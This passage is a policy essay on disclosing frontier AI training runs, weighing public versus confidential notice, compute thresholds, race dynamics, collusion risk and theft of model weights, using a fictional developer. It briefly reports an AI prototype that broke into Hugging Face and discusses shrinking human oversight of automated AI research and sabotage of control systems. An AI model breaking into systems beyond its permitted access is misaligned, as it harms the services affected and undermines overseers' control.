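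A dishonest company could also get round the scheme by publishing three strings for three different forecasts and later opening only the one that proved right. To prevent this, the regulator would have to number the commitments and allow only one per run. Or the company could refuse to open a commitment if the forecast had become awkward, so the regulator needs a copy of the forecast from the start. Rivals would also learn from a new string that a run is coming, unless every large developer has to publish one each quarter.

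### Who decides what stays secret

Commitment VII and SB 53 both let the company, which has the most to gain from secrecy, make the first decision about what to keep secret. Under the cyberattack rule that the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023, by contrast, a listed company had to disclose a cyber incident publicly within four business days of deciding that the incident was material, meaning important to investors. The company could leave out technical details that would hamper its response, but it could not postpone the disclosure on its own authority.

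Only the Attorney General could authorise a delay, by finding that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay could last up to 30 days, and the Attorney General could add another 30. In extraordinary circumstances, the Attorney General could add a final 60 days, but only for national security. For any longer delay, the company needed an exemption from the Commission. Damage to the company's business was never a ground for delay.

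AT&T used the procedure in 2024, after hackers stole call and text records covering nearly all of its mobile customers. The company learned of the theft on 19 April. The Justice Department approved delays on 9 May and 5 June, and AT&T told the public on 12 July, twelve weeks after it found out. The secrecy was temporary in this case, though one case can't show that the department always judges well.

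For training runs, a similar rule would make part of Tarn's notice public by default, perhaps its name, the threshold it expects to cross, the quarter in which it will start and its evaluators. If Tarn thought that publishing even this would endanger the run, it would have to persuade an official to let it withhold the details, and the permission would lapse unless the official renewed it. That official should probably work outside the AI regulator, which might welcome secrecy about a warning it had ignored. The disclosure deadline would also be harder to manipulate than under the securities rule, where the company itself judges whether an incident is material. A training run either exceeds 10^26 FLOP or doesn't, although companies planning runs near that threshold would still have some room in their estimates.

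The securities rule offers less guidance on commercial secrets, because a company cannot delay its report to protect them. A company reports a cyber incident after it has happened, whereas Tarn's start date and compute describe a plan that rivals could still act on. Lawmakers who want to protect such facts would do better to decide in advance which fields are public and how precisely companies must state them. If officials decided case by case, Tarn would tell them in detail about the harm of publication, but the people who might benefit from the notice would not know there was a decision to contest.

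## The case against reporting individual training runs

Public, regulator-only and divided notice are all ways of reporting individual training runs. Critics would not require developers to report single runs to anyone, because they think a run's size and timing reveal too little about the danger. Some want less regulation of AI, and others want far more oversight than a notice could provide.

### Compute and capability

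A compute figure works as a warning only if larger runs tend to produce more dangerous models. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, found that nearly every major law on frontier AI, in force or in draft, relied on this assumption. Caputo thought it was weakening because developers were running short of text for pre-training. One estimate put the world's stock of text at around 300 trillion tokens, and leading models already used about 15 trillion. Caputo expected companies to look elsewhere for improvements, which they had already begun to find.

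In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason through a problem before answering. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that a much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although its training almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP. A few months later another small model, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in both subjects.

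Such models also do better on many tasks when they reason for longer. A model with a trillion weights performs very roughly two trillion operations for each token it writes. If Tarn's model writes a million tokens on a problem instead of a thousand, it uses a thousand times as much computation and may solve a problem it would otherwise have failed. The figure in Tarn's notice, 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, is the same in both cases.

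The OpenAI prototype that broke into Hugging Face is a more recent example. It was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol but comparable in scale, so a regulator who saw only the two models' compute figures would have had no reason to worry more about the prototype.

Caputo's stronger suggestion, that the scaling up of pre-training might be ending, now looks doubtful. OpenAI credited Astra partly to better pre-training, and Meta plans to expand its Ohio site. Compute still matters a lot, but two runs of the same size can produce models of quite different ability.

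### Staying under the threshold

Elm, another fictional developer, has 30,000 chips like Tarn's and runs them for 90 days at 40% utilisation. Its pre-training uses 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP and costs about $130 million at the price assumed for Tarn. Under a law that counted only pre-training and set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, Elm would not have to report this run, but it would if its engineers raised utilisation to 43%.

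Most of the uncertainty comes from later training. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that when lawmakers first adopted compute thresholds, the standard view was that pre-training would take about 99% of a model's training compute. By 2025 observers put the share of later training at 10–20%. If the share were 1%, Elm's total would be 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP. At 10–20%, it would be between 1.04 and 1.17 × 10^26, and a law that counted all training would cover the model. Cutting two weeks from pre-training could then bring the total back below the threshold while making the model hardly any safer.

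Elm could also release the model after a little reinforcement learning, add the rest in the autumn, and call the result a new model. This would get around a rule that restarted the count at each release. The European Commission's guidelines prevent this by adding up everything the same developer does to a model. Elm might respond by having an affiliate do the later training, so a law would need to treat the two as one developer.

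Other cases are harder to settle with a definition. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether compute should count twice when a run fails and restarts from an earlier copy, and whether a model that keeps learning from its customers is still in training. They also worry about models that help design their successors. Suppose Tarn's new model produces a more efficient design, and Tarn uses that design to train a better model with only 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The successor could be more dangerous than the first model and still fall below the threshold.

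Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that lawmakers could answer such questions, and the Commission has answered several. They worry that the answers must be precise, will need frequent revision and may differ between American states, so that a model could fall under the law in one state but not in another. Regulators would then have to audit training practices just to determine which models the law covered.

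A fixed compute threshold also becomes both too narrow and too broad as technology improves. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability each year. A developer could then match Tarn's 2027 model in 2029 with about 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP and never file a notice. Cheaper chips would also let more companies pass 10^26 with models that were no longer near the frontier. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that too broad a definition puts unnecessary regulation on relatively benign models. Raising the threshold would exempt more of those models, but it would also exempt more of the efficient ones.

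### Covering the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the law cover large developers instead of particular models. It would apply to any company that spent more than a set amount each year on AI research and development, or on compute. Tarn would then be covered all year, whatever models it was training and however it trained them. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with American regulation of banks and insurers, whose risky products also change quickly.

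Some dangers don't come from any one model's abilities. An employee could sabotage the systems that keep Tarn's models under control, or leak a training method that lets a rival match Tarn cheaply. A notice about the March run would be a poor way to learn whether Tarn guards against either. Ball and Ramakrishnan think regulators could examine a company's safeguards against such dangers as part of its activities as a whole.

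A spending threshold is probably harder to avoid than a compute threshold, because a developer that spends too little will fall behind. But Elm could still move some costs to an affiliate, and a small company with a dangerous model would not be covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that only five to ten American firms produce frontier systems, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. If better methods made dangerous models cheap, a spending threshold would miss them, much as a compute threshold would.

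Their argument is also mainly about which companies a law should cover, and it doesn't settle what those companies should report. A law could cover Tarn because of its spending and still require notice of each large run. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave room for this by allowing some duties that concern particular models. The FRONTIER Act's registry does the reverse, listing companies but deciding which ones must register based partly on whether a run exceeds 10^26 operations.

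### Using AI to build the next AI

None of Belfield's eight fields covers what a company does with a model before releasing it, so the notice wouldn't include the plan by Tarn's engineers to have the new model do much of the research for its successor.

Many people in the industry think the danger lies in automating AI research. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter calling on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) interpret the signatories as claiming that the companies are close to fully automating AI research and that doing so would pose serious risks.

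Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the group whose October proposal DiMolfetta reported, wants the government to see how far AI research has been automated. ARI's August blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), proposes that large developers report to the government in confidence every quarter. Each would state what share of its computing power went to AI research that AI systems carried out autonomously, and what share of the results a person had examined. After a major change in automation, a developer would have four business days to file an extra report. ARI modelled the schedule on the reports that listed companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission.

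Suppose Tarn reports that autonomous work took 30% of its research compute in spring 2027 and that staff examined 12% of the results. In the summer, the figures are 60% and 3%. Officials would see that human oversight was shrinking as automation grew, which they could not learn from a compute total for the March run. ARI also hopes the filings would help settle whether automated research leads to runaway acceleration or stalls. At present, ARI writes, the evidence is held by companies that have reasons to keep it private.

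Companies could manipulate these figures too. Tarn could have an engineer approve a thousand results an hour and count them all as examined. ARI anticipates this with a test of "meaningful" oversight, based on whether the supervisor has the time, information and resources to assess the work and whether people can step in before the company uses it. Applying the test would take much more skill than checking a FLOP total.

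### Amodei's checks and the charge of regulatory capture

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for much stronger measures, proposing five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists them as risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with employee-like access, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (in which AI systems build their own successors), and pacing the frontier. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that Amodei also suggested a 60- to 90-day pause before a company may use a new model to develop the next one, and government powers to block training or releases.

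A pause of this kind is one of the strictest proposals for regulating how companies use AI internally, and it would still depend on some of the dates in a run notice. The regulator would need to know when training ended. If Tarn finished training on 31 August 2027 and the pause started then, Tarn could not use the model for research until 30 October at the earliest, or 29 November if the pause lasted 90 days. The regulator would also need a rule about unfinished models, because Tarn's engineers might start using a saved copy in June.

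David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies promote because smaller ones can't afford to follow them. He described the requirements as "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" (quoted in VandeHei and Allen) and said they would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses use. In August he had made a similar complaint about a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that issue American driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

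Cost is a fairly strong objection to audits and resident evaluators, which a young company would struggle to fund. It is a much weaker objection to a notice, because filling in a short form would cost Elm little compared with the $130 million it is spending on the computation.

Lawmakers could also exempt the small models that concern Sacks. ARI's blueprint covers only developers that have trained or begun to train a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long seen risks in smaller models, especially those that people can download and alter. An exemption that protects startups would leave those risks for other laws to address.

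Amodei's principles have so far received little support outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. Some kind of legislation may become more likely in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, though Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks the White House could resist.

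### Compute as a first screen

Supporters of compute thresholds can accept most of the criticism and still point out that a regulator has little other information before training. Nobody can test Tarn's model in February 2027, but Tarn can already state its planned compute, and officials can compare the figure with records of chips and electricity. Caputo grants that regulators can track these resources, and that compute and data roughly predict a model's abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that nobody has found a model property that would be a better trigger.

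Used as a first screen, the compute threshold would only pick out the runs that officials should ask about. Officials would then use tests, forecasts and inspections to find out which ones were dangerous. ARI would use compute this way, despite its interest in internal use. It would have the regulator review the threshold on a fixed schedule and eventually define frontier models by what they can do.

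If a harmless run crosses the threshold, the developer fills in a form and an official reads it. Missing a dangerous run is much more serious, because nobody looks at a run that stays below the threshold. This is a good reason to set the threshold low when the only duty is to give notice, and higher when crossing it brings expensive audits. Elm would be well above Europe's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

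Developers' decisions in 2026 also suggest that the start of a large run matters. OpenAI put its largest planned run on hold in August. VandeHei and Allen report that Amodei disclosed in his essay that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by six weeks. Both companies evidently thought holding back a large run was a useful way to slow down.

### If companies report instead of runs

Replacing run notices with company reports would make some of the dispute less important, because a quarterly filing on automated research would not need to give a cluster's address or the date when a model's weights will be ready. Lawmakers would still have to choose who reads the filing. ARI would keep it confidential and exempt its trade secrets from freedom-of-information requests. The public would get summaries of only the section on safety, evaluation and oversight, which ARI considers less commercially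 sensitive and more useful to outsiders than the rest.

ARI would also have the government publish a yearly report that combines the companies' figures. Because there are only a handful of developers, that report would have the same weakness as industry totals for compute. Outsiders would still have to trust the regulator to act on the confidential filings.

Company reports might not give anyone time to prepare, either. Tarn would file its report for the first quarter of 2027 after its run had started, and the next one after pre-training had ended. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal avoided this by asking companies every quarter about runs they planned within the next six months. Lawmakers could add the same question to ARI's form, but they would then have to decide whether to publish the answers.

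## What competitors would learn, and whether it would speed up a race

Companies object to publishing notices of training runs mainly because competitors would read them. The harm depends partly on how much competitors already know. In February 2027, Alder, one of Tarn's fictional rivals, could buy satellite images, look up building permits, follow the press and talk to chip suppliers. The table compares what Alder might learn from these sources with what it would learn from Tarn's notice.

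| Field | Alder's best guess without a notice | What the notice would add |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | A start in the first half of 2027, if chip deliveries or a leak point to it | The exact start and end |
| Compute | 1.1 to 9.1 × 10^26 FLOP | 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Data | Very little | The amount and the main sources |
| Expected capability | Better than Tarn's current model | Which danger thresholds Tarn expects to approach |
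| Monitoring | The general approach, from Tarn's safety framework | The two-week test schedule |
| Location | The Nebraska site, with 71,000 to 140,000 chips | The exact number of chips, and that this run is there |
| Security | The general approach, from Tarn's safety framework | The RAND level |
| Evaluators | Probably the same groups as last time | Six weeks of testing |

The dates, the data and the expected capability would be mostly new to Alder. For compute, the notice would replace a wide range with one number.

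### What outsiders can find out

A data centre with 100,000 chips is hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes finding such sites through news reports, permits and satellite images, which attackers can use too. Cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation distinguish a data centre from a warehouse. The researchers then count the fans on the cooling units to estimate how much power the chips can draw. They expect their estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six sources put the power of each building between 139 and 190 megawatts.

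Satellite images give rivals an incomplete view of training runs. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, though the share could be anywhere from 30% to 79%. Rivals can also buy the research firm SemiAnalysis's own satellite-based model of data centres, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. But images don't show what the chips are computing, and outsiders often don't know whose work they are doing, because AI companies rent many of them under secret terms. Developers may also spread a run over several sites, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5 and Google with Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*.

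Suppose Alder's analyst finds Tarn's building and estimates the number of chips to within a factor of 1.4. The analyst assumes that Tarn will use all of them for 60 to 150 days, at the 30–50% utilisation that Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives as typical for large runs. That produces the range in the table, from 1.1 to 9.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The true figure could be below this range if Tarn uses only part of the site.

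Outside estimates of training compute stay rough even after a company releases a model. Epoch AI's most confident figures for individual models can be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and its most speculative ones by a factor of 31. Its estimates from benchmark scores were off by a factor of 2.2 on average for models whose compute was known.

Estimates for whole companies are tighter. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated that OpenAI had computing capacity equivalent to 1.25 to 2.19 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. This reveals little about a single run, because only about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024 went to the final training runs of models it released, by Epoch AI's estimate.

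Alder would therefore learn much more about what Tarn is spending on the run from Tarn's compute figure, but not how to train an equally good model. Epoch AI points out that if most of the money goes into exploration, a competitor who learns what works can copy the result for a fraction of the original cost. Belfield's eight fields don't include training methods, so a notice would leave out what is probably Tarn's most valuable secret.

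### Dates, data and forecasts

Some companies announce their runs anyway. In 2025 Elon Musk said that xAI would start training Grok 5 in September (Particle.news, *Musk Unveils Colossus 2, a Gigawatt-Scale xAI Supercomputer to Train Grok 5*). Later that year he told investors that the model was in training, would have six trillion weights and would launch in early 2026 (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*). In an April 2026 post, he listed seven models training at the Colossus II data centre, including language models of one to ten trillion weights (reproduced in Basenor, *SpaceXAI Colossus 2 Is Training 7 AI Models at Once*).

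In May SpaceX, by then xAI's owner, filed a share prospectus that described Grok 5 as "currently being trained at COLOSSUS II". The passage, quoted on a software developer's blog (Willison, 2026), also discloses that Anthropic, a direct competitor, was renting capacity at the same site. The prospectus forecast a "step change" in intelligence for the next generation of Grok, according to *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026). By August the launch had slipped to "before year-end", CometAPI reported.

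Musk's openness doesn't show that these facts are harmless. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) lists reasons economists have found for a firm to disclose its progress, such as showing strength and commitment or persuading cautious competitors to drop out. A company selling shares has another reason to disclose. Tarn might have no such reason, but a law would make it publish anyway.

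Other dates leak to the press. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* describes a memo in which Altman told staff that OpenAI had finished pre-training a model code-named Spud and expected to have it in "a few weeks". Rivals learned this after pre-training had ended, so the leak gave them much less time to react than Tarn's February notice would give Alder. Even in hindsight, Epoch AI had training-time estimates for only 38 leading language models released after 2020.

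Outsiders know least about the training data. Musk said in August that Grok 5 would use the data SpaceX had collected over about 25 years, but such remarks are rare, and California's data summaries come out only once a model is available to the public. If Alder learned that Tarn was training on licensed journals, it could seek licenses from the same publishers. Competitors could also roughly estimate the model's size from the number of tokens and the compute figure.

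The capability forecast would show where Tarn expects to improve most. But Alder might not believe it, and competitors seem to take a finished model more seriously. The Information reported that Altman warned OpenAI's staff to expect "rough vibes" after Google released Gemini 3, and suggested that he might be particularly worried about how Google had improved its pre-training. OpenAI was reacting to a model it could test and a method it had struggled with, and Tarn's notice would contain neither.

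The monitoring and security fields would be of little commercial use to Alder. The evaluators field would help it estimate when Tarn will release the model. Alder could add six weeks of testing to the end of training in August and conclude that the release will come by mid-October, or in September if the testing overlaps with the training.

### Why more information could raise the danger

Better knowledge of Tarn's plans would harm the public if it led Alder to take more risks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) studies this with a model of a race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

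Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the rival. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose Tarn and Alder are the only teams and know each other's capabilities. Tarn leads by Δ and chooses safety s. To overtake, Alder must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, so winning is worth almost s − Δ to it. If Alder lets Tarn win, it gets (1 − e)s. Alder is indifferent between the two when:

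s − Δ = (1 − e)s, which gives s = Δ/e

Tarn chooses a safety level of Δ/e or 1, whichever is smaller, because safety can't exceed 1. If Tarn chose a higher level, Alder would gain by overtaking. If Tarn chose a lower one, it would be taking risks it didn't need to take to stay ahead.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, Tarn's safety level is 0.5. Alder could overtake only by dropping its own safety level below 0.2, and winning that way would be worth at most 0.2 to it. Losing is worth 0.4 × 0.5, also 0.2, so Alder has no reason to overtake. Tarn's safety level matches the formula Armstrong and colleagues give for the top team. Tarn wins and has a 50% chance of causing a disaster. Its safety level would fall to about 0.17 if its lead were only 0.1, and it could take every precaution if its lead were 0.6.

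Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know only their own capability, and teams that don't know even their own. They drew capabilities at random between 0 and µ, so a large µ means skill matters more than risk-taking. The table applies their formulas to two teams with an enmity of 0.6.

| µ | Disaster risk if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If both teams know both |
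|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 58% | 48% |
| 2 | 0% | 21% | 27% |
| 3 | 0% | 9% | 19% |

In the lower two rows, publishing capabilities raises the danger. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when it is weak, but a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When capabilities are public, even a strong leader takes risks if the other team is close behind, and close races are more common than races between two weak teams. At high values of µ, doubling µ cuts the risk to about a quarter in the private race but only to about half in the public one.

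The top row is an exception that Armstrong and colleagues also found. When µ and enmity are both fairly low, publication helps, because a team that would have taken risks out of fear may learn that it has a comfortable lead. With enmity of 0.6, publication stops helping once µ rises above about 1.6.

### When information lowers it

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins, but research also involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, gave the state with the lower score a chance. If k₁ and k₂ are the two scores, the first state wins with probability:

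exp(m k₁) / (exp(m k₁) + exp(m k₂))

The number m is the race's "decisiveness". A state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins 52% of the time when m is 1, 65% when m is 6 and 88% when m is 20. When m is low, luck mostly decides the race, so a state gains little by cutting corners.

In this model, publishing capabilities leads states to compete less if they discover a wide gap, but to cut safety to get ahead if they discover they are close. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main plotted example (µ = 1.44, enmity = 0.9), public information is safer than private information when decisiveness is below about 6 and more dangerous above it. That threshold changes with µ and enmity. As luck becomes more important, both sides in a public race quickly take more care. In a private race, a state's chance of winning changes less at first, so it adjusts more slowly.

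Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development and high near the end, when everyone knows what works. Frontier AI companies have often overtaken one another, which suggests that a small lead hasn't decided much so far. That could change if one of them fully automated its research, which the employees who signed the letter of July 2026 apparently thought was close. On this model, public notice is safer now than it would be near the end of the race.

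The calming effect depends on laggards giving up, or at least slowing down. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, supports this when competitors are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable. In those cases, the laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. People may behave differently, as the title of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests. If they do, a notice showing Alder that it is well behind could make it less careful.

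### Plans are not capabilities

In both models, teams learn each other's exact ability to build the AI. Tarn's notice would contain only plans and a forecast that it "may" reach one danger threshold. The compute figure is only a rough guide to capability, and Alder already knows a good deal about Tarn. A notice would therefore move the industry only part of the way from private to public information, so its effect, good or bad, should be smaller than the differences in the table.

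Both models also involve a single race for one prize, whereas AI companies sell competing products and release new ones every few months. Coming second therefore costs a company sales but seldom ruins it, which suggests low enmity. With an enmity of 0.2, Tarn's lead of 0.3 would be more than enough for full safety. Hostile governments could also read a public notice, and the enmity between them is probably much higher.

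How Alder could use the information matters most. It would struggle to enlarge its own run in time, although xAI brought Colossus II online in 91 days, according to SpaceX's prospectus. It could more easily shorten its safety testing to release a model before Tarn does. The end date and the testing schedule would encourage this most, because together they give Alder a date to beat. A law could make the six weeks of testing public and keep the end date confidential until release. Nobody has measured how AI companies react to notices of rivals' runs, though economists have studied how drug companies react to rivals' trials.

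A binding testing plan would change the race in another way. In the earlier example, Tarn chose a safety level of 0.5 to stay ahead. If the law held Tarn to a published plan that amounted to full safety, Alder could overtake with a safety level just under 0.7. Winning at that level would be worth almost 0.7 to Alder, and losing would be worth 0.4, so it would do so. Tarn would lose the race, but the risk of disaster would fall from 50% to about 30%. Tarn would have good reason to oppose the rule unless it also bound Alder.

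Notices could also help companies that want to stop. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms compete while the advancing frontier exposes them all to a common disaster. When that risk is high relative to profits, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If firms can't properly observe one another, they enter a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that the others will stop first. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), the main choice is also whether to stop, and governments either pause completely or race with a 15% risk of catastrophe.

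In these models, knowing whether a run is taking place matters more than knowing how much compute it uses. When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that its largest planned run was on hold, outsiders had to take its word. If every large developer had to give notice of its training runs, and a regulator checked the notices against chip and electricity records, the absence of a notice would be fairly good evidence that a company had held back. Rivals could learn this without seeing the contents of any notice.

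### Racing against an imagined run

Secrecy can also speed up a race by causing companies or countries to overestimate their rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly to catch up. When the United States discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Similarly, Albert Einstein, who had urged the American government to pursue the atomic bomb, later said he would have done nothing for it if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

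AI companies could make the same kind of mistake. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that earlier GPT models had each used roughly a hundred times as much computation as the one before. On that trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pre-training, but OpenAI didn't follow it. A competitor that had planned for a run of that size would have been responding to one that never happened. A competitor that cut its testing short to beat Grok 5's announced launch in early 2026 would also have done so unnecessarily.

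Publicity can start races too. The United States gave its satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, then put its own satellite into orbit four months later. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret, and Emery-Xu and colleagues think this helped it avoid a race with its rivals. They chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases show that both effects can happen but not which is more common.

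A notice would correct an exaggerated fear only if rivals believed it. Tarn might falsely announce a very large run to frighten Alder into giving up, as Khrushchev hoped to do to the United States with exaggerated claims about Soviet missiles. Penalties for false notices would discourage this, and a regulator could check whether Tarn had reserved enough chips.

Notices under an American law would do little to correct fears about Chinese developers the law doesn't cover. Open sources can help a little. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a November 2026 report on Huawei's Horinger data centre and China's shortage of computing power. Such work can show that a country lacks the chips for a feared training run, but if it has them, someone still has to find out how their owner is using them.

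### Whether rivals could use notices to coordinate

Published plans could also lead companies to compete less. American and European law forbids rivals from agreeing to limit competition, and sensitive information can help them reach or keep such an agreement. Belfield notes that competition policy sometimes treats cost structures and release dates as sensitive. Tarn's notice would give rivals clues about both.

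Suppose all five frontier companies would like to spend less on training and keep selling their current models for longer, but each is afraid to wait because another might release something better. With public notices, Tarn could announce a smaller run and see whether Alder did the same. If Alder announced a large one, Tarn could return to its original plan the next quarter. After a few rounds, the companies might settle on smaller or later runs without discussing it, and customers would wait longer for better models. Some safety advocates would welcome the delay, but companies could just as easily use the arrangement to save money on testing.

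Competition law still treats private exchanges more strictly than public notices. If Tarn emailed its plans to Alder alone, Alder could adjust its own while customers and smaller competitors knew nothing. A published notice also reaches customers, investors, new entrants and the competition authorities, who can all react to it. If a law requires the notice, it is also harder to argue that Tarn published it as part of a bargain with Alder. Where companies need to share sensitive security information with one another, Belfield suggests sharing only what is necessary or passing it through a third party or a government.

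Publication doesn't entirely remove the risk of collusion. In 1992 the US Justice Department sued eight airlines, alleging that they had used advance announcements in a shared fare database to negotiate price increases. The airlines settled. In 2016 fourteen container shipping lines agreed to change how they announced price increases after the European Commission raised concerns that the announcements let them signal their intentions to one another without committing to charge customers those prices.

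The airlines and shipping lines chose what to announce and could easily change their minds. A compulsory notice with fixed fields and penalties for false statements would leave Tarn much less room to bargain in public. But if Tarn's chief executive said in an interview that the company would postpone its run if Alder did too, that remark could raise a competition problem even if the notice did not.

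## What thieves and hostile states would gain

Competition authorities can punish a rival that misuses Tarn's notice, but they have no power over a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service. A gang would want the weights. A hostile state might also want them, or want to delay or sabotage the run.

If Tarn's notice is public, every attacker learns a little, but Tarn knows exactly what they have learned and can write the notice with them in mind. If only a regulator holds it, attackers learn nothing until one of them gets into the regulator's files, and that intruder then learns everything, including the address, the dates, the guards and the staff checks. Divided notice carries both risks. None of the main proposals would require a company to hand over its model's weights, so a stolen notice could only help someone plan to steal them. How much it would help depends on how well Tarn protects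 the weights.

### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual scale of five security levels, each defined by the most capable attacker that a company could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, a few days, $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, a few weeks, $10,000 |
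| 3 | A cybercrime syndicate or a disloyal employee | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's hackers on a routine operation | A hundred people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, on an operation they treat as a top priority | A thousand people, several years, $1 billion |

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to write down what a data centre would need to reach Level 5. It assumes attackers whose skills are years ahead of anything publicly known.

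The leading companies are well short of that. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below Level 3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) summarises the same story but puts both companies below Level 3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But in August Anthropic had described attacks by sophisticated insiders, and by states using previously unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for its safeguards, and said no other frontier developer could stop them either.

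OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company encrypted saved copies of Astra, tightened access to them and paused internal work that did not meet the new rules. These measures improve security, but OpenAI's statements don't give a RAND level, and outsiders can't tell from the measures which attackers the company could now stop.

Tarn's fictional Level 3 security is therefore about as good as the real leaders have managed. At that level, a determined state could probably break in without the help of a notice, though a notice might save it some time. A criminal gang probably couldn't break in even with one, provided the notice left out the details of Tarn's defences. A notice would matter most when attacker and defender are closely matched, for example if Tarn had reached Level 4 and faced a state's ordinary hackers.

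### What an attacker would look for

An attacker choosing between companies would care most about expected capability and security. Publishing Tarn's forecast that its model may reach the threshold for cyberattacks would make Tarn a more attractive target than a rival whose model is unlikely to reach it. A public statement that Tarn is at security Level 3 and another company is at Level 2 would point a thief to the second company.

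To a thief choosing when to strike, the end of training matters more than the start. On 1 March Tarn's weights are nearly random and worthless. By the end of May they are valuable, and by the end of August they are finished. A saboteur would be interested in the whole period, because an interruption would waste some of the $430 million that Tarn is spending on computation.

The location of a training run matters to a saboteur but much less to a thief working remotely from another country. It also would not necessarily show where every copy of the weights is. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, said that companies sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own machines, though they are increasingly confining them to data centres.

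Disclosing the exact amount of compute, the quantity of training text or the number of weeks set aside for testing would give thieves and hostile states almost no help. Anyone planning to steal a frontier model already knows it is valuable, and would not change the plan on learning that training used 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP instead of 4 × 10^26. The names of the evaluators would help slightly more, because they show who else will have access to the model.

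Some of the most successful copying does not depend on advance notice of a training run. In September 2026, American security agencies warned that six China-based companies had extracted abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers (eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026)). Distillation requires access to a working model, usually one already on sale, so keeping Tarn's plans secret in February would not prevent it in September.

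### Swire's account of when secrecy helps

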